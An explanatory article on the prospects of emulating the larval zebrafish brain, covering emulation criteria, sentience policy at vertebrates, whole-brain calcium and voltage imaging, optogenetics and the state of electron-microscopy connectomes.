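# Emulating the larval zebrafish brain, and whether rules on artificial sentience should stop at vertebrates

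## What is a brain emulation, and why is the larval zebrafish likely to be the first vertebrate?

A brain emulation is a computer model that does what a brain does by reproducing the internal processes responsible. The animals closest to being emulated are the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the larval zebrafish, all of which are very small. The zebrafish (*Danio rerio*) is a striped freshwater fish that laboratories breed in large numbers. Neuroscientists mostly study its larvae at five to seven days post-fertilisation (dpf), when they are a few millimetres long and nearly transparent. Only the zebrafish is a vertebrate, an animal with a backbone, so it matters most of the three to a proposal to allow the emulation of invertebrates but not vertebrates.

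Brains work through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals and influence one another at synapses. At most synapses one neuron releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more likely or less likely to fire. Most neurons in fish and mammals fire in spikes, all-or-nothing pulses that last about a millisecond.

A brain model replaces each neuron with a formula. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the result as a long chain of functions that feed into each other. Its example is a fruit fly model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. The group used the wiring diagram of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each model neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether those connections excited or inhibited it.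 The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

Brain emulation is limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. An ordinary gaming computer can run a network the size of a fly's brain, but even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and researchers have to find values for them that match a living animal.

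### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, terms that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

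Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

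A zebrafish larva swims along with stripes that move beneath it, a reflex that keeps it in place in a current. A programmer could simulate this, possibly very accurately, with a table of how real larvae usually respond to each speed and direction of the stripes. An emulation would have to pass the image through model eyes and model neurons with the fish's own wiring, and the activity of those neurons would have to produce the swimming.

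The "chosen level" of detail can vary widely. One modeller might include only neurons and their connections, another might add hormones, and a third might go down to individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues regard which details are necessary as an open empirical question.

### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

To give the word some content, the survey's authors propose a minimum that a model must meet before anyone calls it an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, reduce it to five requirements:

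- The model includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, constrains the model's wiring.
- The model has varied cell types, where a cruder one would use a single generic neuron throughout.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons. A point neuron is a single unit with no internal shape: it adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold.
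- It runs on the timescale of spikes. A model that moves forward in steps of a second would fail, however well it predicted the average activity.

The report's text and the website define "approximately all" differently. In the text, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the real brain's neurons. The website's threshold is 95% of the neurons, across 95% of the brain's volume. For a brain of 100,000 neurons, a modeller could leave out up to 10,000 under the first definition and 5,000 under the second.

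These five requirements are quite weak. A model could meet them all and still be a poor likeness of the animal, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately and measure it by how well the model's predictions match the animal. The requirements also leave out plasticity, the changes in wiring that come with experience, so a minimal emulation might be unable to form a lasting memory. Schons, who co-wrote the report with Zanichelli, is stricter in his own essay, where he argues that any viable emulation needs plasticity, some cells other than neurons, and modulatory systems such as hormones. He says no existing model has all of these.

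An announcement in March 2026 showed why the definitions matter. The startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete fruit fly brain emulation to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. FlyWire, the project that mapped an adult female fly's brain, counts 139,255 neurons, so Eon's model covers about 90% of them, which is roughly at the report's threshold but below the website's.

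The company's chief executive then seemed to confirm that it had "uploaded" a fly, and posts about it drew millions of views. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. By September hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies that played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track of the game and failed on others, which is the same weakness the diary model has.

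### How the larva compares with other animals

Zanichelli and colleagues cover five organisms, and their figures give a sense of the distances involved.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 dpf | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 |
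| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

By neuron count, the larval zebrafish is closer to the fly than to the other vertebrates in the table. Its brain has twice the volume of the fly's but, on these figures, fewer neurons, and the next vertebrate has 700 times as many neurons as the larva. The larva also has far fewer neurons than an adult zebrafish, which has about 10 million.

Estimates of the number of neurons in the larva's brain differ. Erin O'Shea, the president of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, gave about 80,000 in NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project by the institute's Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google to map the wiring and activity of one six-day-old larva, gives about 140,000, the same as a fly's. The estimates may differ partly because the larval brain grows daily and partly because each group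 counts different parts as brain. By either estimate, the larva and the fly are modelling problems of about the same size.

### Why the larva is practical

The larval zebrafish is likely to be the first vertebrate emulated mainly because it is transparent. Researchers can engineer its neurons to glow when active and watch nearly the whole brain under a microscope, through the intact skin and skull. The brain measures about 0.4 by 0.8 by 0.25 millimetres, thin enough for light to reach most of it. In a fly, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and scatter the light. The worm is transparent too, but it bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons.

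The larva also breathes through its skin until about day 15, so an experimenter can set it in agarose, a clear jelly, without anaesthetic or paralysing drugs, and it still gets oxygen. It can also survive for long periods without food, so a recording session can last for hours.

The larva also has few enough behaviours to list, but they are varied enough to test a model. From the third or fourth day, larvae make slow forward swims, fast escapes in which the body bends into a C, and J-shaped turns to line up on prey. They follow moving patterns and swim towards light. By day five they stop reacting to a stimulus that keeps repeating, and they can learn to avoid a place where they have received electric shocks. They start to gather in groups only around day nine or ten, after the age at which most whole-brain recordings are made.

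The larva also appeals to researchers ultimately interested in the human brain because its neurons communicate by spikes, as those of mammals do, whereas many of the worm's neurons use graded signals that rise and fall smoothly. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a model of the larval fish to serve as a proof of principle, because success with one vertebrate brain would support the whole approach. They see almost no clinical or industrial use for the model itself.

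The larva has drawbacks too. Its brain develops so quickly that larvae only hours apart in age can differ in brain structure, which makes it hard to combine data from several fish. In wild-type larvae, pigment begins to block the view of the brain after the first week or two. A fish with its head held in jelly also cannot hunt or socialise normally.

Schons expects that the first emulations of simple organisms such as fruit flies or fish larvae "could arrive within years". The larval zebrafish has two possible rivals among vertebrates. One is *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and has about 650,000 neurons. In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would make this fish the focus of its whole-brain imaging. But McMurray (2026) reports in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that the campus plans to develop the technology on flies and larval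 zebrafish first. O'Shea told NPR that she would be "ecstatic" to understand just one complex behaviour of *Danionella*, such as schooling, in ten years. It would hardly matter for a rule about vertebrates which of the two came first, since both are fish.

The other rival is the mouse, which Eon Systems plans to emulate within two years. That looks very unlikely, because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 was one cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 in the whole brain.

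### Nociception, pain and sentience

This raises a moral question only if the animal, or a copy of its brain, can feel. Three terms need to be distinguished.

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, such as heat, acid or a cut, together with the responses that follow. It can happen without any feeling. When a surgeon cuts into an anaesthetised patient, nerve endings in the skin still send signals and the heart rate may rise, but the patient feels nothing. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies such signals in someone who is awake. Pulling away from a hot surface shows that an animal has nociception, but further evidence is needed to show that it feels pain.

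The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defines a sentient being as one capable of "valenced" experiences, those that feel good or bad. Pain and pleasure are the standard examples, but hunger, fear and comfort would also count, and Birch allows that some animals might be sentient without feeling pain. He uses brain emulation to distinguish sentience from intelligence, since an emulated animal brain might be sentient without being impressive at solving problems.

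Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so Birch proposes two categories for making policy under uncertainty. For a system to be a *sentience candidate*, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. An *investigation priority* falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity already affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

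Calling something a candidate therefore doesn't mean that it feels, but Birch holds that people act recklessly or negligently if they create risks of suffering for a candidate without ever asking which precautions would be proportionate. His definitions refer to "systems", so they can apply to software as well as animals, and an animal's age can matter as much as its species. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates but wants more research on larvae.

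### Where a line at vertebrates would fall

Should a rule against artificial sentience allow emulating invertebrate brains but forbid or restrict emulating vertebrate ones? Would such a rule stop emulation at the zebrafish, and would that be a sensible place to stop?

No government is known to have such a rule for software, so the line is a proposal to be tested. "Stop at fish" could mean either that researchers may emulate fish but nothing beyond them, or that they may not emulate fish at all. A line at vertebrates has the second meaning. Researchers are likely to emulate the adult fruit fly and then the larval zebrafish, and the rule would permit the fly but forbid the zebrafish.

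## How is activity across the whole brain recorded?

To emulate a larva's brain, modellers need to know how its neurons behave in a living fish, so that they can set the model's adjustable numbers and check its predictions. Most of this information comes from calcium imaging, which relies on the fact that calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers breed fish whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. They then shine a laser on the brain and film the neurons as they brighten and dim.

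### One recording, step by step

A good example is the recording behind ZAPBench, a public dataset and test for models that predict brain activity. Alex Chen and Misha Ahrens made the recording at Janelia from a single larva six days after fertilization. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

The fish came from a line that makes a green calcium indicator, GCaMP7f, in nearly all its neurons. The indicator stays in the cell nucleus, which makes it easier for software to tell one neuron from the next. The experimenters dipped the fish for 10 to 30 seconds in a toxin that stops nerves from driving muscles. They then set it in agarose and cut the jelly away around the head and along the top of the tail. (The paper's main text describes the fish as able to move its tail, but under the protocol in the appendix it could not have done so.)

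A paralysed fish can still try to swim. Its brain sends the usual commands, and the motor nerves carry them to muscles that no longer respond. Neuroscientists call this fictive swimming. The experimenters recorded the electrical signals in the motor nerves by attaching a glass pipette to each side of the tail with gentle suction.

A projector showed moving stripes beneath the fish, and a computer used the nerve signals to control them by a simple rule:

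stimulus velocity = drift speed − gain × swim power

Swim power is the strength of the nerve signal, and gain sets how far a swim of that strength carries the fish through the virtual scene. Suppose the stripes drift forward at 10 units per second and the fish swims with a power of 4. With a gain of 1, the stripes slow to 6, so the fish still seems to be drifting backward. With a gain of 2, they slow to 2, and the fish nearly holds its place. For the first ten minutes, the experimenters switched every 30 seconds between a low gain and one twice as high, and the fish adjusted its effort to match.

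This was one of nine visual conditions in a session of about two hours. In others the fish saw drifting dots, flashes of light and dark, a scene lit on only one side, stripes that rotated or moved sideways, and a sudden pulse of current that pushed it out of position. For 15 minutes the stripes moved forward whatever the fish did, which can make larvae give up swimming for a while. In another condition the projector showed nothing, so the microscope could record spontaneous activity.

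A light-sheet microscope scanned the brain throughout the session. It spread blue laser light into a thin horizontal sheet so that only one layer of neurons glowed at a time, and a camera photographed that layer from above. The sheet and the lens then moved up by 4 micrometres for the next picture. Each scan of the whole brain consisted of 72 pictures and took 914 milliseconds. The session produced 7,879 scans, which together contained about 1.5 trillion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

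Turning this film into a record of individual neurons took three more steps. The first was motion correction, because the brain slowly changed shape during the session and its neurons shifted position. Shifting or stretching whole images was not enough, so the software had to treat each scan as an elastic mesh of springs and pull it into line with a sharper reference image from the beginning of the session.

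Next came segmentation, which means finding the outline of every cell. People labelled 2,176 neurons by hand, and a neural network trained on their labels found the rest, for a total of 71,721 probable neurons. The last step was to extract an activity trace for each of them. Raw brightness is a poor measure, because some cells make more indicator than others, so the team used the change relative to each cell's own baseline:

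ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

Here F is the neuron's current brightness and F₀ is its baseline, the 8th percentile of its brightness over the surrounding six minutes or so. A neuron that brightens from a baseline of 200 to 260 has a value of 0.3. This gives a table of 71,721 neurons by 7,879 time points, or about 565 million numbers. Models that forecast the next half-minute of this table mostly beat simple averages, but they could still improve a lot.

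### From a thousand neurons to most of the brain

Older microscopes scanned a laser spot across the brain point by point. In *Fast functional imaging of multiple brain regions in intact zebrafish larvae*, Candelier, Panier and colleagues (2013) put the limit of this approach at about 1,000 neurons, or 1–2% of the brain, recorded five times a second. A light sheet is much faster because it lights a whole layer of the brain, and the camera records every point in that layer at once.

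In the same year Ahrens and Philipp Keller used a light sheet to record about 80,000 neurons roughly once a second. The Scientist's *Fish Brain on Film* described this as nearly every neuron in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 80–90%. Later groups have mostly gained speed by covering less of the brain, or have accepted a slow scan in return for some other advantage.

| Method | Neurons per fish | Scans per second |
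|---|---|---|
| Light sheet, 2013 | about 80,000 | about 1 |
| SCAPE (angled light sheet), 2019 | about 6,000 | 26 |
| Two-photon, 2021 | 52,000 | 1 |
| DaXi (angled light sheet), 2022 | about 40,000 | 3.3 |
| Light sheet, ZAPBench, 2025 | 71,721 | 1.1 |
| Light sheet, WARP, 2026 | about 77,000 | 2 |
| Voltage imaging, 2026 | 12,935–19,039 | 200.8 |

The fraction of the brain these numbers represent depends on the estimate of its total neuron count. ZAPBench's 71,721 neurons would be 92% of a brain of 78,000 but only about half of the 140,000 that the Fish Fire&Wire project counts. Zanichelli and colleagues guess the fraction is 70–80%. Every such recording misses some neurons because they lie in the shadow of the eyes or in tissue that scatters too much light.

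Light-field microscopy is another way to record faster. The microscope captures a whole volume in one snapshot, using small lenses to record the direction of the light as well as its brightness. Software then works out the depth of each source. Prevedel, Yoon and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous whole-animal 3D imaging of neuronal activity using light-field microscopy*, recorded larval brains this way 20 times a second. However, a single snapshot covering the full thickness of the brain is too blurred to distinguish tightly packed neurons reliably.

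The fullest new calcium dataset, WARP, also includes gene expression. *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution* (Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink, 2026) describes the method, in which researchers film a behaving larva's brain, physically swell the same tissue, measure its gene expression, and match the results cell by cell. The dataset covers three larvae for about 70 minutes each, according to *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (2026). The gene data should help modellers, because even a minimal brain emulation needs varied cell types and a neuron's brightness alone is a poor guide to its type. Janelia reports that most neurons with matching gene profiles also had more strongly correlated activity.

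Recordings of many fish tend to be shorter or less complete. *Spontaneous Brain Activity Emerges from Pairwise Interactions in the Larval Zebrafish Brain* uses recordings of about 80,000 neurons in each of 11 larvae, but only five to eight minutes per fish, at rest. Another dataset, which *CAPT* (2026) uses to train a model, has 15 sessions from 12 fish, averaging about 33,000 neurons per session. A modeller can therefore have two hours of data from one fish or a few minutes from each of several, and neither helps much in working out which patterns are common to all larvae and which are particular to one fish.

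### What calcium signals miss

Calcium imaging is slow because the microscope takes time to scan the brain and because the calcium signal rises and falls much more slowly than the voltage that causes it. A faster camera helps only with the scanning time.

Motor neurons in zebrafish embryos can fire in bursts at 40 hertz (Hz), or 40 times a second, with spikes 25 milliseconds apart. If a neuron kept up that rate for a full second, a microscope that images it once a second would record one brightness value for 40 spikes. A modeller could use that value to estimate roughly how active the neuron had been, but not when any of the spikes occurred.

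Now suppose a second neuron also fires 40 times in that second, always 5 milliseconds after the first. Reversing the order would not change either brightness value. But the order matters a great deal for working out which neuron drives the other, since a spike cannot cause an earlier one. The scan makes this worse, because the microscope takes most of a second to move through the brain from bottom to top, so two values from the same scan may come from moments almost a second apart.

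Real circuits do use timing this fine. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) reviews an experiment on a group of midbrain neurons in larvae that were swimming fictively. Some neurons fell silent when a swim began. Others fired only for the first 20 to 30 milliseconds, and a third group fired in step with the swimming but slightly later than the signal in the spinal cord. The neurons that fired at the start may carry the command to swim, while the third group may carry a copy of the command back to the brain. In a recording with one scan a second, both groups would brighten at about the same time.

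Calcium imaging also reveals little about voltage changes too small to trigger a spike, including the effects of inhibition. A neuron that is silent because nothing excites it can look the same as one that is silent because another neuron inhibits it, and a model would need to treat the two differently.

### Voltage imaging

Voltage imaging avoids the slowness of calcium signals by using a different protein, which sits in the cell's outer membrane and changes brightness with the voltage across it. It is much harder than calcium imaging. A larval neuron is only about 5 micrometres across, so it has little membrane to carry the indicator, and its neighbours' membranes lie almost against its own. A spike changes the brightness by about 10%, whereas calcium signals often exceed 50%.

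The microscope also has to collect enough light in a tiny fraction of a second. If it detects N photons from a neuron, random variation in their number produces noise of about 1/√N. The noise is 1% with 10,000 photons but 10% with 100, which is as large as the signal from a spike. *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* describes photons as a budget that researchers must divide between sharpness, speed and signal quality.

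In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have come closest to recording spikes across the whole brain. A heavy microscope lens cannot easily move up and down hundreds of times a second, so they kept it still and changed the focus by moving a mirror that weighs about a hundredth of a gram. Two fast cameras together took about 6,000 pictures a second, enough to scan 30 layers of the brain 200.8 times a second.

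An earlier version of this work, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite, reported about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons from one fish. The version published in August 2026 covers four fish and reports lower counts. The researchers outlined between 17,419 and 25,552 cells per fish and kept between 12,935 and 19,039, at most about a quarter of the brain's neurons. They discarded the other outlined cells because passing blood cells bent the light sheet and cast moving stripes across the brain, causing flicker that could look like spikes.

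Even at this speed the microscope misses some spikes. Wang and colleagues filmed a single layer 1,000 times a second, then kept only every fifth picture to imitate the whole-brain recording, and 30% of the spikes were lost. Their indicator responds and resets in less than a millisecond, so its response to a spike can begin and end in the 5 milliseconds between pictures. In simulations with a slower indicator, which takes several milliseconds to reset, 99.7% of the spikes were still detected.

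The recordings are also short. Most trials lasted about 35 seconds and the longest continuous recording lasted 200 seconds, partly because the indicator loses half its brightness after about 210 seconds of laser light. The experiment used roughly 33 times the light power of whole-brain calcium imaging, although the researchers found no sign of extra cell damage in the tissue afterwards. A 35-second trial contains about 7,000 scans, nearly as many as the two-hour ZAPBench session, but it covers far less of what the fish can do. Wang and colleagues did not measure behaviour.

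### What the fish cannot do under the microscope

All the recordings described so far come from fish that could not swim away, partly because free larvae move so fast. They dart at up to 10 centimetres per second and can turn at 600 degrees per second, so the microscope has to track them. Some groups move the chamber to cancel the fish's movement, but this changes how far, how fast and how often the fish swims. Others steer the microscope's view with mirrors. Recordings of free-swimming fish are also less sharp or cover a smaller area, and the calcium signal is still too slow to follow a hunt.

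Virtual scenery restores only part of the sensory feedback a fish loses when it is held in place. The fish sees the scenery move as if it were swimming, but it does not feel water flowing past or its body turning. If it is paralysed, it also gets no feedback from its muscles. A model fitted to such data may therefore be accurate for a fish held in jelly watching stripes but quite wrong for one chasing prey.

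The laser is also a problem because fish can see the blue and green light that makes most indicators glow, and some of it scatters into their eyes. In ZAPBench, one laser entered from the side of the head and one from the front, between the eyes, and the side laser switched off whenever it would have hit an eye. Wang and colleagues blocked the light to the eyes with a small opaque disc. Neither method removes scattered light completely, so some of the activity in the visual parts of the brain may be a response to the laser.

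Two-photon microscopy mostly avoids this by using infrared light, which the fish cannot see. The indicator glows only at the focus of the beam, where two infrared photons arrive almost together, so the microscope has to move that focus through the brain. This has kept two-photon recordings at about one scan a second. The fish's eyes still absorb the infrared light, and direct exposure can kill the fish.

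Another gap is in recording neuromodulators, substances such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond, often across large parts of the brain. Two larvae could have the same wiring and see the same stripes but behave differently because their neuromodulators differ. Researchers have sensors that work in zebrafish for dopamine, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and a few other substances. But they lack sensors for most of the zebrafish brain's more than 100 neuropeptides, which are small proteins that carry signals between cells.

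Existing sensors are very informative. Böhm and colleagues describe a study in which researchers imaged voltage in serotonin neurons while larvae learned how hard to swim. The researchers also measured serotonin, glutamate (the main excitatory transmitter) and GABA (the main inhibitory one). When a swim began, a burst of GABA silenced the serotonin neurons. What the fish saw then triggered a release of glutamate, and the neurons rebounded more strongly if the swim had worked well. When the researchers destroyed the nearby GABA neurons, both the silence and the rebound weakened. A calcium recording of the serotonin neurons alone would have shown little of this sequence.

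Cells other than neurons are easier to add. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* recorded astroglia, a type of supporting cell, across the whole brain at two to three scans a second.

### Recordings and cause

If neuron A always fires just before neuron B, A may be driving B. But a third neuron, C, might drive both and reach A first. Recording A and B can't distinguish these explanations, and even recording all three may not. The direct test is to make A fire when it otherwise would not and see whether B fires too.

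In optogenetics, researchers breed fish whose neurons make a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In larvae, they have used this method to find neurons that move the eyes, set the direction of a turn or stop a swim. Most of these experiments targeted small regions, because reliable control of single neurons is still difficult. One recent system can record the whole brain of a freely swimming larva and stimulate a chosen region whenever the fish pauses.

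Doing this for every neuron is much harder. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (Morra, Fouke et al., 2026) lists the obstacles: the number of combinations, heating of the tissue, light damage, fading of the fluorescent proteins and the time required. In the paper's simulations, estimating how likely one neuron was to respond to another took about ten trials. Ten trials for each of ZAPBench's 71,721 neurons, at an assumed ten seconds per trial, would take 83 days without a break, and the larva would outgrow the stage under study long before then. Testing every possible group of neurons would take far longer, since even 24 neurons can form more than 16 million groups.

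Morra and colleagues use a method that keeps a running estimate of every connection and next stimulates the neurons whose effects are most uncertain. They tested a version that stimulates several neurons together on data from real larvae. With only 5% of the trials, it came closer to the result of exhaustive testing than the other methods they compared. But they replayed trials they had already collected, and the exhaustive testing covered a chosen set of targets, not the whole brain. They note that nobody has a true map of this kind for the larval zebrafish against which to check the results.

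The effects of neurons on one another have been measured much more completely in the worm C. elegans than in the larval zebrafish. In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effects on 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicted, because some of them bypass synapses. The zebrafish neurons recorded in ZAPBench form about five billion such pairs.

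Without this kind of data, modellers can still use recordings to reject any model whose neurons are active at the wrong times, and to find patterns worth testing. Wang and colleagues, for example, shone ultraviolet light on larvae and saw activity spread over about 200 milliseconds through the optic tectum, the main visual area, usually from its outer side towards the middle. That fits the known anatomy, since fibres from the eye enter the outermost layers, but they present it as a hypothesis that someone could test by stimulating or destroying particular neurons. A modeller could reproduce the same wave with a chain of neurons that excite one another or with a shared input that reaches each neuron after a different delay. The two models would match the recording equally well but predict different results if someone silenced the outer neurons.

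## How complete is the wiring diagram?

A wiring diagram could settle some questions that recordings leave open. For the wave across the optic tectum, a complete connectome would show whether the neurons have the synapses that a chain would need. Nobody appears to have published a finished connectome of a larval zebrafish. Researchers have imaged at least four larval brains finely enough to see synapses, and software has traced the neurons in them, but people have checked only part of the results. Work on the adult fruit fly is well ahead, since FlyWire has proofread all the neurons in its map of one fly's brain.

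### From a fish to a map

The thinnest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres across, too thin to tell apart with an ordinary light microscope. Researchers who map synapses therefore mostly use electron microscopes, which need a dead, dehydrated sample stained with heavy metals. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure for a larva seven days after fertilisation.

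Petkova and colleagues anaesthetised the fish, uncovered its brain and soaked it in glutaraldehyde, which fixes tissue by locking its proteins in place. The brain has to be exposed for enough of the fixative to reach it. When Hildebrand, Cicconet and colleagues (2017) immersed whole fish for *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish*, the skin and membranes kept too much of it out. Petkova and colleagues then stained the tissue with osmium, uranium and lead, which make membranes stand out under the microscope. They replaced the water in the tissue with resin and baked the resin hard. The fish lay in a hole punched in a block of rat tissue, because knives tend to cut badly where tissue meets bare resin.

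Over four and a half days, a machine with diamond knives cut the block into 17,500 slices and collected them on 110 metres of tape. Each slice was 30 nanometres thick, less than 1/2,500 the width of a typical human hair. A microscope with 61 electron beams photographed the slices that contained brain, using pixels 4 nanometres wide. The images cover about 90% of the brain and take up 370 terabytes. The machine skipped 387 slices and the team left out another 39 that were too damaged, but no more than two consecutive slices were missing. Longer gaps would have made it much harder to follow thin branches across them.

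The slices stretch and wrinkle when they are cut and handled, so they had to be aligned next. Software stitched together the pictures of each slice, matched the slice to its neighbours, and pulled it into place using a simulated mesh of springs, like the one in ZAPBench's motion correction. It also matched slices about 17 apart to keep small errors from adding up to a large drift.

A program called a flood-filling network then traced the neurons. It starts inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. It can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons together. Merges do more harm because they are harder to repair and create connections that don't exist, so the team set the software to avoid them, even if that meant more splits. They also stopped it from joining any two cell bodies.

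Another network detected 29.5 million synapses running from an axon, a neuron's output branch, to a dendrite, an input branch, and 9.5 million between axons. A manual check suggested that about 15% of the detected synapses were false. The software also reversed the direction of about one synapse in ten, which the team corrected with another program.

The last step is proofreading. A person inspects a neuron in three dimensions, looks for branches that stop for no good reason, attaches the missing pieces and cuts away anything that belongs to another cell. This takes between ten minutes and an hour per neuron in Petkova and colleagues' data. In an earlier zebrafish dataset, eight neurons took about one hour each to proofread after automatic tracing, compared with an average of 58 hours each to trace by hand, including the repeat tracings needed for accuracy. At 58 hours per neuron, tracing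 a brain of 100,000 neurons would take one person 2,900 working years.

### How much of an unproofread map is usable

The automatic tracing of Petkova and colleagues' fish contains about 250 metres of neuron branches, but no neuron in it is complete. Only 51 metres, about a fifth, connect to a cell body. The rest is in pieces, including more than 7 million axon fragments that each have at least one synapse.

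Axons are much harder to trace than dendrites because they are thinner and travel further. On average, the software could follow the receiving side of a synapse back to a cell body in a little over 30% of cases, but it could do this for the sending side in fewer than 2%. A modeller needs to know both cells. If success on each side were independent, both cells would be known for only about 0.6% of synapses, or fewer than 200,000 of the 29.5 million. Petkova and colleagues say that the dataset is not a complete connectome. They had proofread about 1,500 cells, little more than 1% of the neurons.

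Even so, a partly proofread map can be very useful for a specific question. Researchers had noticed that a group of excitatory midbrain neurons was active when a threatened fish's heart rate changed, and suggested that they control the heart through the vagus nerve. Their axons run right beside the nerve. Petkova and colleagues reconstructed 111 of the midbrain neurons, 393 of the vagus nerve's motor neurons and 139 of the cells that feed into those motor neurons. The software had detected five synapses linking the two systems, but all five were false. The midbrain neurons instead connected to cells involved in movement.

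The map also supported a theory about how larvae decide which way to turn. Larvae can add up evidence about moving patterns over several seconds, and modellers had guessed that they do this with neurons that keep exciting one another, while each side of the brain inhibits the other. Starting from four neurons, the team traced a network of 915 and found both kinds of connection. Their absence would have been strong evidence against the theory.

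### What each dataset added

Hildebrand and colleagues made the first series of electron microscope images to cover a whole larval zebrafish brain. They cut a larva, 5.5 days after fertilization, into nearly 18,000 slices about 60 nanometres thick. To save time, they imaged the whole brain at about 19 nanometres per pixel and only selected regions at 4 nanometres. The whole-brain images were too coarse for tracing every neuron, so they traced the axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes them easy to see. They followed 2,589 segments with a combined length of about 40 centimetres.

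In 2022 another group published images of a larva at 5 dpf, with smaller pixels and slices 25 nanometres thick. The resolution was fine enough to find synapses across the whole brain except the retinas. The group had also recorded part of the same fish's brain while it watched moving stripes, and matched 208 of the recorded neurons to cells in the images. The automated work is finished, but Zanichelli and colleagues expected in 2025 that proofreading would take a few more years.

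Petkova and colleagues added information about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Before fixing their fish, they photographed fluorescent labels that marked excitatory neurons in one colour and inhibitory neurons in another. They matched about 41,000 labelled neurons to cells in the electron microscope images. In mammals, the shape of a synapse is a good clue to whether it is excitatory or inhibitory, but zebrafish have no such simple rule, so the team trained an artificial neural network on about 69,000 synapses from labelled neurons. It classified 83% of new examples correctly.

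That is a poor rate for a single synapse, but an axon usually releases the same main transmitter at all its synapses, so they can be pooled. Suppose the network labels all four synapses on an axon as excitatory. The team's calculation assumes that the network is right 80% of the time. An excitatory axon would then give this result with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and an inhibitory one with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. For an axon of some other kind the label is a coin toss, so the probability is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. If all three kinds were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the axon is excitatory is:

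0.41 / (0.41 + 0.0016 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.86

This method gave a type to about 40% of the loose axon fragments. Harvard and Google have put the dataset online, where anyone with a Google account can browse it and researchers can apply for permission to correct neurons.

The "other" group in this calculation combines the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and similar substances. A second reconstruction from 2025, *Multiplexed Neuromodulatory-Type-Annotated EM-Reconstruction of Larval Zebrafish*, distinguishes many of these types. It covers more than 170,000 cells and 25 million synapses. The researchers used an enzyme, APEX2, to mark the neurons that release noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin, hypocretin (which helps to control wakefulness) or glycine. They found that noradrenaline neurons in one small hindbrain area receive signals about movement mainly close to the cell body and sensory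 signals further out. But they inferred the main excitatory and inhibitory types from an atlas of other fish, whereas Petkova and colleagues had labelled them directly. A modeller who wanted direct labels for both these types and the neuromodulatory ones would have to combine data from two animals.

### Fish Fire&Wire

The most important dataset for emulation is Fish Fire&Wire, because it combines the activity and the wiring of one whole brain. A modeller can therefore use a neuron's actual inputs to predict how it will respond, then check the prediction against that same neuron's recorded activity. If the activity and wiring came from different fish, the modeller could only guess which neurons matched.

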